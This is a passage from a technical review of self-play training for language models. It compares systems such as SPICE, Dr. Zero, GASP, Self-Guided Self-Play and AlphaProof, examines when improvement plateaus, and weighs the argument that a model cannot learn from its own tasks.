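Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, not the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. The table strongly supports this for self-written Python programs, but they tested only one 4-billion-parameter model on one kind of task, and every proposer reward had the same basic shape. The gate also runs every program, so it provides information about the truth that helps even a solver rewarded only for agreement.

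The runs lasted at most 700 steps, which may be too short to show a slower collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, the most stable majority-vote runs collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even though the problems were sound.

A validity check also cannot detect pointless tasks, such as the copied theorems in *CompassPlay*, which were valid. Bailey and colleagues address this with a Guide, a model that scores how relevant and natural each proposed theorem is.

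### Valid programs with the wrong meaning

A program can also run without errors and still give the wrong answer to the question it was meant to answer. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju trained Qwen3-4B-Base to misread "at most n" as "less than n", then started self-play. The proposer wrote a one-sentence description of a function and a program to implement it. The solver saw only the description and the input, and the program's output served as the reference answer.

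The list [3, 5, 7] has three values that are at most 7, but the proposer's program would count only those below 7 and return 2 every time it ran. Of the first-round tasks like this, the researchers could check 431, and all of them had the answer that comes from misreading "at most" as "below". After three rounds, the solver was right on no more than 3% of test attempts.

Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this result was almost guaranteed, because they had planted the error in the model's programs as well as its answers. Accuracy rose to between 23% and 58% when the original model, which didn't have the error, wrote the reference programs. That result is more informative, but in practice nobody would know in advance which model was free of a given mistake.

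A difficulty filter can even preserve a model's mistake, because it discards tasks that would correct the mistake if the solver fails them as consistently as it fails impossible ones. The researchers had also taught the model to count "the k-th smallest" from zero. The original model's programs gave the right answer to 395 of 428 such tasks in one round, but the solver almost never did. The filter kept only tasks with one to seven successes in eight attempts, so it admitted one of these tasks in the first round and 73 over six rounds. At the end, the model still gave the mistaken answer in 96% of attempts.

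Correcting the first error made the model worse at lists that didn't contain the limit itself, because almost every list in the training tasks did. On lists without it, the model increasingly also counted the next value above the limit, for example including 17 among the prices of at most 16. In one run, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 38% in three rounds.

### Drawing questions from documents

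*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bases the proposer's questions on a collection of 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question, and takes the answer from the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage, so the proposer has information that the solver lacks, even though both roles share one network.

The proposer's reward for a correctly formatted question is

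reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

where v = s(1 − s) and s is the solve rate over eight attempts. The reward is 1 when four attempts succeed, 0.82 for two, 0.37 for one and 0.04 for none. A badly formatted question earns −0.1.

The questions became more demanding during training. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, the proposer at first asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it described an alien planet whose moon produces perfect eclipses and asked how far away the planet's star must be. Answering that requires the ratio between size and distance.

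The table shows average scores on seven mathematics and four general reasoning benchmarks. In the "stronger proposer" column, a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Stronger proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
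| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE had the highest average for all four models. For OctoThinker-8B, however, SPICE's score is identical to the best competing score on seven of the 11 benchmarks. That many ties would be surprising between separately trained models, so the size of the lead needs independent confirmation.

The documents account for less than half of the improvement. In a separate comparison on the 4B model, self-play raised the score from 35.8 to 43.9 with documents and to 40.7 without them. The choice of documents also affected what the model learned. Mathematical documents alone gave averages of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while general documents alone gave 44.4 and 37.0.

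The reward's shape mattered about as much as the documents. A flat reward of 1 for any question with mixed results lowered the mathematics average by 2.0 points and the general average by 3.4. The reward can therefore affect how much a stable system learns, although a gate may matter more for preventing collapse.

### A document doesn't guarantee a good question

SPICE's validity check covers only a question's format. If the proposer misreads the passage, training treats the misreading as the correct answer. The proposer can also ask about an arbitrary detail that the solver cannot work out. With four answer options, the proposer would still receive an average reward of about 0.68 on such a question if the solver guessed at random.

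Some systems therefore ground questions in documents and add a check. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer uses a search engine to build a question. The question is accepted only if the solver can answer it correctly from the documents the proposer found, without searching. This removes questions that the documents don't support. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) doesn't rely on the proposer's answer at all. A teacher that can read the document supplies the answer, and the solver trains without the document. Neither method catches an error if both models that read the document misread it in the same way.

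*WIST* (2026) generates questions from web pages. It uses rules to check each question's format and skips a page if none of its questions gets a mix of right and wrong answers. This avoids training on pages that yield only trivial or impossible questions, but a poor question can still produce mixed results.

*CasePlay* (2026) measured how often SPICE produces poor questions from medical case reports. Among questions that the solver got right exactly half the time, 31.3% scored 0.6 or less on a quality scale covering how well they combined clues, how much reasoning they needed and how plausible the wrong options were. Training on the better questions raised the average on seven benchmarks from 63.1 to 64.3, compared with 63.5 for a random selection of the same size.

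The proposer also kept returning to the most obvious facts in each report. SPICE's questions covered only about 33% of the source material, and further training added little. *CasePlay* lists up to four clinical points per report in advance and assigns them to the proposer in turn, which raised coverage to 42%. With this change and a reward for question quality, the average score reached 66.2, compared with 63.7 for SPICE and 62.4 for R-Zero. The solver grades the quality of the questions, so its blind spots can affect the grades.

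### Searching for harder questions

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer a starting document and a search engine that covers English Wikipedia. Given an article about a bridge, the proposer might search for the bridge's engineer, then for the engineer's birthplace, and write a question about where the bridge's engineer was born. The solver gets only the question but can use the same search engine. It is therefore trained to find information, whereas SPICE's solver has to rely on information stored in its weights.

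The system sets the length of each chain. Of every ten questions, four need only the starting document, three need one search by the proposer, two need two searches, and one needs three. Without such a schedule, proposers rarely go beyond a single step. When Yue and colleagues added search to R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models, over 93% of each system's questions were of the simplest kind.

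In Dr. Zero, the solver attempts each question five times. If k attempts succeed, the question's difficulty reward is (5 − k)/4, or zero if none or all succeed. GRPO would compare several questions from the same document. Dr. Zero writes only one question per document and compares it with questions that have the same number of steps but come from other documents. This cuts rollouts per document from 20 to 6, and the compute for training the 3B proposer for one round from 85 GPU-hours to 33.

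On seven question-answering benchmarks, the 3B model gave exactly the right answer 32.6% of the time, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, a search agent trained on human-annotated questions, and 25.6% for R-Zero with search. The 7B model reached 37.2%, slightly below Search-R1's 38.4%, then fell to 36.0% after another round.

Removing the starting document lowered the 3B model's first-round score from 30.4% to 24.5%, the largest drop from any change the researchers tested. The proposer could still search, so access to outside information was not enough by itself. The starting document seems to matter because it gives the proposer subjects it would not have chosen.

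Dr. Zero prompts the proposer to support every step with a source, but no separate check enforces this. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong and ambiguous answers remain. *SearchMaster* (2026) has the proposer record a chain of evidence for each question and uses a frozen verifier to judge the solver's answers. Freezing at least keeps the verifier from changing along with the model it judges.

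### Adding human examples

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe R-Few, which adds human-labelled questions to R-Zero. Each of the proposer's prompts includes between zero and five of them. The solver trains on a mixture of human and self-written questions, filtered to keep those of medium difficulty. The human-labelled pool is 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000, or about 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which is far more than the handful the name suggests.

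The table gives averages over nine benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full set.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few beat R-Zero on both the 4B and 8B models. SPICE did better than R-Few on the 4B model, but R-Few with 5% of the data did better on the 8B model. Yu and colleagues took the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero from the SPICE paper instead of running those systems themselves. The two papers' scores for the same untrained 8B model differ by 4 points on one competition test, so a gap of about a point between R-Few and SPICE is weak evidence that either is better.

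The human examples seemed to keep the proposer from drifting. In R-Zero, a measure of varied wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions became extremely long, which added new word combinations without new ideas. R-Few's questions kept a steady length and variety while getting harder. R-Few's benchmark gains are harder to attribute, because the solver also trains directly on the human examples, with extra weight. Yu and colleagues didn't test the examples in the prompt separately from those in training.

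### Working toward unsolved problems

Documents and examples give the proposer topics to write about, but don't identify the skills the solver lacks. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) uses real programming problems that the model cannot solve. The researchers selected 146 "goalposts" from 601 problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The starting model, several models trained on real problems, and the released Absolute Zero model had all failed to solve these goalposts, with 100 attempts per model on each problem.

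The proposer reads a goalpost and writes an easier variant, called a lemma. The system keeps the lemma if its solve rate is between 30% and 70%. The proposer then writes a harder version of the lemma, called a lift, without seeing the goalpost again. The system keeps the lift if its solve rate is between 10% and 50%. It also rejects any proposal that is too similar to an earlier one.

One goalpost is to count the cells a man in iron armour can reach in a grid where magnets stop him from moving. The lemma is to find the largest connected group of open cells in a maze, and the lift adds diagonal connections. All three require finding which cells are connected.

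The table shows results on 216 newer problems, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Real problems only | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP and real problems | 19.9% | 34.5% |

GASP leads Absolute Zero by about 2.5 points at 20 attempts. The researchers chose the best checkpoint of each GASP run using the same test problems, and they compared three GASP runs with a single released Absolute Zero model. Removing the similarity check lowered the average only from 33.7% to 33.0%, but it made results vary much more between runs because some proposers began to repeat themselves.

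Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once, while ordinary training on the goalposts alone solved none. Each run solved only three to six, and goalposts solved at one checkpoint were often unsolved at the next.

GASP never checks whether a lemma or lift brings the solver closer to the goalpost. Jana and colleagues found that the proposer often borrowed a problem's story instead of its underlying idea, and made tasks harder by adding constraints. Such tasks can pass the checks on validity, difficulty and novelty without teaching the skill the goalpost requires.

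## Long training runs: where improvement stops

GASP's goalposts, the hard problems that guide its proposer, can also be used to measure when improvement stops. If the solver attempts the same goalposts in every round, researchers can count how many it has ever solved and see when that number stops rising. Bailey and colleagues built Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) around this test and ran it for about 200 rounds, compared with three or four for R-Zero and ten for J-Zero.

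### Why a short run can mislead

A method that improves quickly at first may level off at a lower solve rate than a slower one. Suppose two methods start out solving 50% of the problems. Method X has a ceiling of 60% and makes half of that gain in 0.3 million attempts. Method Y has a ceiling of 67% but needs 1.5 million attempts to make half of its gain.

| Attempts so far | Method X | Method Y |
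|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 55.0% | 52.8% |
| 1 million | 57.7% | 56.8% |
| 4 million | 59.3% | 62.4% |
| 8 million | 59.6% | 64.3% |

Anyone who stopped at a million attempts would choose X. These figures come from the curve that Bailey and colleagues fit to their results:

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R_C is the share of problems solved after C generations (outputs sampled from the model), R_0 is the starting share, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the point at which half of the possible gain has happened, and B sets how sharply the curve bends. (The table uses B = 1.)

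The share counts every problem the model has solved at least once, so it can never fall. It rises even for a model that learns nothing, because each extra attempt could succeed by chance. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), which used the same measure for an earlier theorem prover, therefore compared its trained model with one that only kept sampling, and the trained model's count grew much faster. Bailey and colleagues make the same comparison and add a stricter one, with a model that trains on the hard problems by ordinary reinforcement learning but has no proposer.

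A ceiling estimated this way is an extrapolation. When Bailey and colleagues removed the last 30% of the data from their main run, the estimate fell by 1.6%. When they refitted the curve to 100 random halves of the data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.1%, so they treat differences smaller than this with caution. Neither check measures the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

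### A proposer, a solver and a Guide

SGS works on theorems in Lean. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the theorem and writes a simpler one that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and the Lean compiler checks the proofs.
3. A third model, the Guide, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.
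4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems it proves more than half the time. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the Guide's score.

Each of the three roles starts as a separate copy of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model already trained heavily on Lean. The Guide at first put only 54.7% of its scores in the right format, so Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini before self-play, then kept it frozen during self-play.

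The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers. The first is Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, 1 − s, which here also drops to zero for the easiest 30% of theorems in the batch. The second is the Guide's score:

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance ranges from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. A theorem scores zero if its total is negative or its complexity is 3 or 4. The table applies the formula to an invented case where the target is an inequality about the sides of a triangle and none of the new theorems is among the easiest 30%.

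| New theorem | Solve rate | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inequality with the sides in order of length | 2 of 8 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| The same, with a premise it doesn't need | 2 of 8 | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 | 4.5 |
| The same, joined by "or" to several unrelated claims | 1 of 8 | 0 (too complex) | 0 |
| A simple fact about prime numbers | 1 of 8 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |

The rubric penalizes clutter much more than irrelevance. The fact about primes has nothing to do with triangles, but its reward is two thirds of the highest in the table. The formula would give an exact copy of the target 3 points, but copying wouldn't help because a theorem the solver can't prove has a difficulty reward of zero.

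The name "self-guided" slightly overstates the model's role. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the theorems the proposer was writing, and instructed the Guide to mark down theorems with the flaws they found. A proposer might therefore get past the Guide with a new kind of useless theorem.

### The test on 3,323 theorems

The targets come from a large public collection of mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed theorems that two existing provers found easy, along with any that one of the provers could disprove. They then took a random 5,000 and dropped those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible, which left 3,323. Some false theorems may remain, so even a perfect prover might not reach 100%.

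SGS had a fitted ceiling of 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues describe as 7% higher than that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning run. They seem to mean percentage points, since the ordinary run had solved 59.5% of the theorems when it ended after 4 million generations. The gap between the two ceilings is several times the uncertainty of the fit. SGS also passed the ordinary run's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, so the conclusion that SGS can solve more theorems doesn't depend on extrapolating the SGS curve.

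After 8 million generations, SGS had solved about 130 (almost 10%) of the 1,346 theorems that the ordinary run never solved. Self-play therefore reached theorems that one long run of ordinary training had missed, but the comparison is biased toward SGS because the ordinary run scores zero on this set by definition and had half as many generations. A second ordinary run with a different random seed would probably solve some of the 1,346 too.

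After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four attempts at each. By then the smaller model had made more than a thousand attempts at every theorem and had trained on its successes. The comparison helps show how hard the theorems are, but it doesn't mean the smaller model had become the better prover in general.

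Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 theorems that SGS solved. As the solver got closer to proving one of them, a larger share of the theorems the proposer wrote for that target were suitably difficult for training. They took this as a sign that the new theorems helped the solver work up to the target. This is weak evidence, because the proposer got better at judging difficulty throughout the run, so the share would have risen even if the new theorems had not helped.

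### What happens without each part

| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved theorem | Guide | Proposer trains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Between "no Guide" and ordinary training |
| No unsolved theorem | No | No | Yes | No better than ordinary training |

Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem made the most difference. Without one, the proposer received a fixed prompt asking for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. It learned to write many theorems that were hard for the solver, but practising on them did not help the solver prove more targets. That version also lacked the Guide, so it should be compared with the version in the "no Guide" row, which still did much better than ordinary training.

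*CompassPlay* provides some indirect support. Its Lean experiment used the same targets and the same 7B prover, but its proposer started from theorems that the solver had already proved. With a difficulty reward, it solved 2,010 targets, barely more than the 1,977 that Bailey and colleagues solved in about as many rounds of ordinary training without a proposer. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different code and spread their attempts differently, but self-play that starts from solved theorems seems to have gained little.

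The case for the Guide is less clear, although it had a large effect on the generated theorems. Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have a conclusion made of alternatives joined by "or", and SGS stayed near that level. Without the Guide, the share rose above 80%, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the target set. The solver could prove far more of the new theorems than before, which gave it more to train on, but it solved fewer targets.

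But the ceiling fell by only 1.6 points. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a gap this size could easily be chance. The full system stayed ahead at every stage of training, which is better evidence than the fitted ceilings, although successive points in one run aren't independent. I think the Guide clearly prevents the drift toward cluttered theorems and probably helps the solver a little.

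The small loss may also be due to timing. The version without the Guide began to produce many more solvable theorems only at about 4 million generations, halfway through the run, and the solver was practising on the real targets throughout. A run of 1 million generations would have shown no collapse, and the loss might be much larger after 50 million.

### When the solver loses variety

The proposer can also fail because of the way the solver trains. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more alike, a change known as entropy collapse. (Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words.)

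Suppose the solver has four ways to approach a theorem and only one of them works. If it picks one at random each time, it succeeds in about two of eight attempts, and the proposer earns a difficulty reward of 0.75. If training has left the solver with a single approach, all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. The proposer earns nothing in either case, so it can't learn which theorems are at the right level of difficulty.

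Bailey and colleagues saw this happen with CISPO, a close relative of GRPO. The solver's entropy fell quickly, solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. With self-play, the fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer.

Their preferred method, which trains only on correct proofs of harder theorems, kept entropy stable in SGS. Without a proposer, entropy declined slowly under the same method. They suggest that the proposer's theorems help keep the solver varied, and that a varied solver gives the proposer a clearer reward. They don't rule out methods like CISPO, but think these would need an extra term that rewards variety or keeps the solver near its starting point.

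### STP, the closest earlier system

SGS builds on the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP; Dong and Ma, 2025), which trains one model both to propose theorems and to prove them. The proposer learns from earlier theorems that the solver could only just prove, and the solver learns by imitating its own correct proofs. During training in Lean, the model generated 51.3 billion tokens and proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large public collection. The best previous result, from a method without a proposer, was 13.1%.

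STP's proposer starts from a theorem the solver has proved and looks for a slightly harder one, while SGS's proposer starts from one the solver can't prove and looks for something easier. STP can therefore keep producing theorems of the right difficulty for the solver without getting closer to a particular goal. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's theorems tended to cluster on a few topics even when the starting statements varied, and that training could become unstable as the theorems changed.

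Bailey and colleagues ran STP's released code on their own targets after tuning its learning rate. STP was ahead until about 1 million generations, when SGS overtook it, so a test that ended earlier would have favoured STP.

Bailey and colleagues say they trained for much longer than earlier work. That is true if you count passes over the problems, since SGS went through its targets more than 230 times. But SGS generated just over 6 billion tokens, and STP's original run generated roughly eight times as many. STP spread its effort over many more theorems, so its run is weaker evidence of what happens when a system keeps working on the same hard ones.

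### AlphaProof's problem variants

The simplest way to stop a proposer from gaming its reward is not to train it. In Bailey and colleagues' test, a frozen proposer was better than none, but the supply of useful theorems shrank as the solver mastered the kinds the proposer could write, and by the end the system was close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

They compare this version to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, whose proposer also gets no training of its own. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the prover as a 3-billion-parameter network combined with a search program, first trained on about 80 million Lean problems. When it meets a theorem it can't prove, Google's Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps.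 A copy of the prover then trains on the variants and the original.

The table shows the share of problems solved on two test sets, one from past International Mathematical Olympiads and the other from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing time per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 12 TPU-hours of search, no variants | 43.7% | 39.4% |
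| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad this way, after two to three days of training on each.

These results don't show a frozen proposer running out of useful tasks. Ten times as much compute added another 4.4 points on the Olympiad problems and 10.6 on the Putnam problems. One likely reason for the difference from SGS is scale. SGS writes one new theorem per target in each round, or about 200 over a whole run, while AlphaProof trains on hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof also gives promising variants back to Gemini to generate more, for up to 15 cycles, so the variants can move further from the original problem even though Gemini never changes. The SGS result may apply only to small proposers that write few tasks.

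The gains from variants are harder to separate from the gains from extra compute. Fifty TPU-days is 100 times as much compute as 12 TPU-hours, and the table doesn't include a 50-TPU-day search without variants.

### Longer runs of other systems

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports the longest comparison outside theorem proving. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds with several self-improvement methods, including R-Zero, Absolute Zero and R-Diverse. In every run, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell.

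In the R-Zero run, accuracy on 500 held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round, then fell to 38.3% by the eighth and 28.9% by the fifteenth. The solver's solutions also became less varied. Across eight attempts at a problem, the average number of different correct solutions fell from 2.6 at the peak to 1.4 at the end. R-Diverse reported five rounds of improvement, but it declined later in this test, which suggests that its penalty on repetition delays the decline without preventing it.

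Wang and colleagues also propose an early warning. After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. A difference near zero means the next round adds little new material. In the R-Zero run, the difference reached zero one round before accuracy peaked, and in the other runs it dropped below a set threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping training once the difference had stayed low for two rounds raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%.

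This works for stopping training in time, but it measures how unfamiliar the text is, not how useful. Theorems padded with "or" clauses would probably be unfamiliar to the small model at first, so the warning might come late for the kind of collapse that Bailey and colleagues found. Adding selected outside problems after the stopping point raised the mathematics average by another 2.1 points, which suggests that the model could still learn but was gaining little from its own questions.

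In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) start both models from random weights. The proposer writes programs in a tiny language, and the solver learns to predict the bytes they print. Rewarding difficulty fails here because the proposer can make any output harder to predict by adding random bytes. The researchers instead reward programs that move the solver's parameters in the direction they have moved over the second half of training so far. Random bytes shouldn't do this because they give the solver nothing consistent to learn.

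The solver never trained on natural data, but it got steadily better at predicting text, images and speech over a budget of up to 34 billion tokens. The improvement followed a power law, L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the prediction error, C is the amount of compute and E is a floor. The solver improved much faster with the adaptive proposer than with randomly chosen programs. No model can predict natural data perfectly, so the floor isn't evidence that self-play plateaus. Predicting bytes is also very different from solving problems, and the results don't show whether reasoning would improve in the same way.

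### How long the published runs are

| System | Model size | Length of run | Where improvement stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 4B | 4 rounds | After round 3 |
| J-Zero | 4B and 8B | 10 rounds | No plateau reported |
| R-Zero, Absolute Zero and others, rerun by Wang and colleagues | 4B | 15 rounds | All declined; R-Zero after round 4 |
| Absolute Zero's deduction task, with a strict gate | 4B | Up to 700 steps | After about 440 steps |
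| Dr. Zero, Yue and colleagues | 3B and 7B | A few rounds | 7B fell in the last round; 3B rose slightly |
| Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues | 32B | 150 updates | No plateau reported |
| STP, Dong and Ma | 7B | 51.3 billion tokens | Behind SGS after 1 million generations in a rerun |
| SGS, Bailey and colleagues | 7B | About 200 rounds | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| AlphaProof's variants, Hubert and colleagues | 3B, plus Gemini | 500 TPU-days per problem | Still improving |

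The lengths of these runs aren't directly comparable, because a round of R-Zero is 20 training steps, while a round of SGS is about 35,000 generations. Where no plateau is reported, the run may just have ended too soon to reach one. Wei and colleagues describe their results as early.

No system in the table combines a large model with a long run. The 32B model had only 150 updates, and the runs that lasted long enough to estimate a ceiling used 7B models. Bailey and colleagues expect SGS to work better with larger models, because a stronger proposer should write better theorems, but they haven't tested this. They also doubt that a frozen Guide would be enough for the hardest problems, because the solver needs different stepping stones as it improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour the kinds of theorem that were soon followed by a proof of the target.

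One reason for the gap is the amount of compute that long runs need. In *CompassPlay*, a single run of a 7B model through 150 rounds of theorem proving with a difficulty reward took 4,652 GPU-hours, or about 24 days on its eight GPUs. Many projects are far smaller. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, from September 2026, trained both roles for one epoch on four GPUs.

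## Whether a model can learn anything new from its own tasks

A self-play run may level off because its reward or verifier is faulty. Some sceptics argue that it would level off even if both worked perfectly, because a model can't learn anything new by training on its own output.

### The argument that self-play adds no information

The argument has four steps:

1. The model writes the tasks and the solutions, so the training data come from its own weights.
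2. Processing data can't add information about the world that the data didn't already contain.
3. Training on these data therefore can't tell the model anything about the world that it lacked.
4. So self-play can only rearrange what the model already holds.

The claim about processing is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, X the model's weights, and Y the tasks and solutions the model writes. Then

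I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. For example, a model that doesn't know whether a river is 300 or 400 kilometres long can write a thousand questions about the river without getting any closer to the right figure.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) raises this objection and gives the usual reply, that models contain "hidden knowledge" that is difficult to access. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical but accepts that more computation can improve access to information. Its example is a list of zeros with a single 1 at an unknown position. A procedure that reads only part of the list may miss the 1, and one that reads the whole list will find it, but neither can extract more information than the list contains.

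One of the argument's two weak points is the claim that all the training data come from the weights. This is true of R-Zero, where the answers come from the solver's own votes, but in Absolute Zero, running code in a Python interpreter can show that the model is wrong.

The word "rearrange" is also very broad. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so by the same reasoning AlphaZero would have learned almost nothing by playing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use AlphaZero in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to show why this conclusion is wrong. Standard information theory assumes unlimited computation, so it doesn't count what a learner with limited computation gains by working things out.

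### Multiplying two primes

Suppose a proposer multiplies the primes 1,009 and 2,003, gets 2,021,027, and asks for the factors. Setting the question takes one multiplication, and so does checking an answer. A solver that tries each prime in turn needs 169 divisions to reach 1,009. With two ten-digit primes, the proposer still needs only one multiplication, but the solver needs at least 50 million divisions. (Faster methods exist, but they still take far more work than multiplying.)

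The product of two primes determines its factors, so a solver with unlimited time gains no information from seeing them. But a solver with limited time might notice, with practice, that if a product of two large primes ends in 7, the primes must end in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9. That rule follows from multiplication, which the model already knew, but it rules out many candidates and works for other numbers too.

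In their position paper on learnable information, Liu and colleagues accept the sceptics' point that self-play creates no new information in the standard sense. They reply that posing a task and checking an answer often take much less computation than solving the task, and that training can turn some of the work of solving into patterns the model can reuse.

### Separating structure from noise

To measure those patterns, Liu and colleagues use a quantity that Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity. Imagine sending someone a set of data in the form of a program that predicts the data, followed by corrections for whatever it predicts badly. A longer program may need fewer corrections. The best program, P*, makes the total as short as possible:

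P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

Here X is the data, |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data, and E is an average. The total then splits into two parts:

S(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity or learnable information

H(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))], the part that still looks random

The program has to run within a time limit, and Liu and colleagues also limit its size. Both parts therefore depend on the learner as well as the data.

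A learner can pick up little from a million alternating zeros and ones or from a million coin tosses, because a short program predicts each as well as possible. The alternating digits need almost no corrections to the program's predictions. The coin tosses need a million bits of corrections, because the best prediction is that each side is equally likely.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so researchers estimate S by training a neural network:

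S ≈ Σ [log₂(1/P_i(Z_i)) − log₂(1/P_M(Z_i))]

Z_i is the i-th piece of training data, P_i is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished model. The sum measures how much better the finished model predicts the data than the model did before training on each piece. Finzi and colleagues call this a crude estimate and also give a more rigorous one that is slower to compute.

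The researchers tested the idea on cellular automata, in which a fixed rule updates a row of cells step by step. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They gave language models a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Progress in training | Learnable information | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
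| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | Low | High |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | High | Medium |

The three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run. Rules 30 and 54 both produce hard tasks, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn, a difference that a solve rate doesn't show.

### What the reply proves

Liu and colleagues support their reply with a theorem about one-way permutations, functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Y = f(X) for such a function and X is a random string of n bits, then

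H(X | Y) − H(Y | X) ≥ c log n

for some constant c. So working backward from the answer leaves more apparent randomness than working forward. The theorem assumes that such functions exist, which nobody has proved.

But H is what the learner can't predict, so the theorem doesn't show that the harder direction contains more learnable structure, and it may contain none. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure random-number generator looks almost completely random to a limited learner and has almost no epiplexity. The earlier Python program that repeats a calculation a million times poses much the same problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a task this far beyond the solver is noise to it.

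An experiment with chess records gives better evidence that reversing a problem can add structure. Finzi and colleagues trained some models to predict the final board from a game's moves, and others, on the same games, to predict the moves from the final board. The second task gave higher values of both H and S. The difference disappeared in models trained with little computation, probably because they had learned only surface patterns.

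The reply therefore refutes the claim that the data processing inequality makes self-play pointless. It doesn't show that a trained proposer will write tasks from which a model can learn much, and epiplexity doesn't measure whether the patterns help with any particular problem.

### Three conditions for continued progress

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play keeps working only if the amount of learnable information in its tasks keeps rising. They propose three conditions:

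- **The proposer and verifier keep pace with the solver.** Otherwise the tasks become too simple for it. A difficulty reward helps only partly, so they suggest having the improved solver turn good solutions back into new questions.
- **The model's capacity grows.** It may need more parameters to store new patterns, or more reasoning time per task. With a fixed limit on reasoning, a solver may fail because it runs out of room, even if it knows the method.
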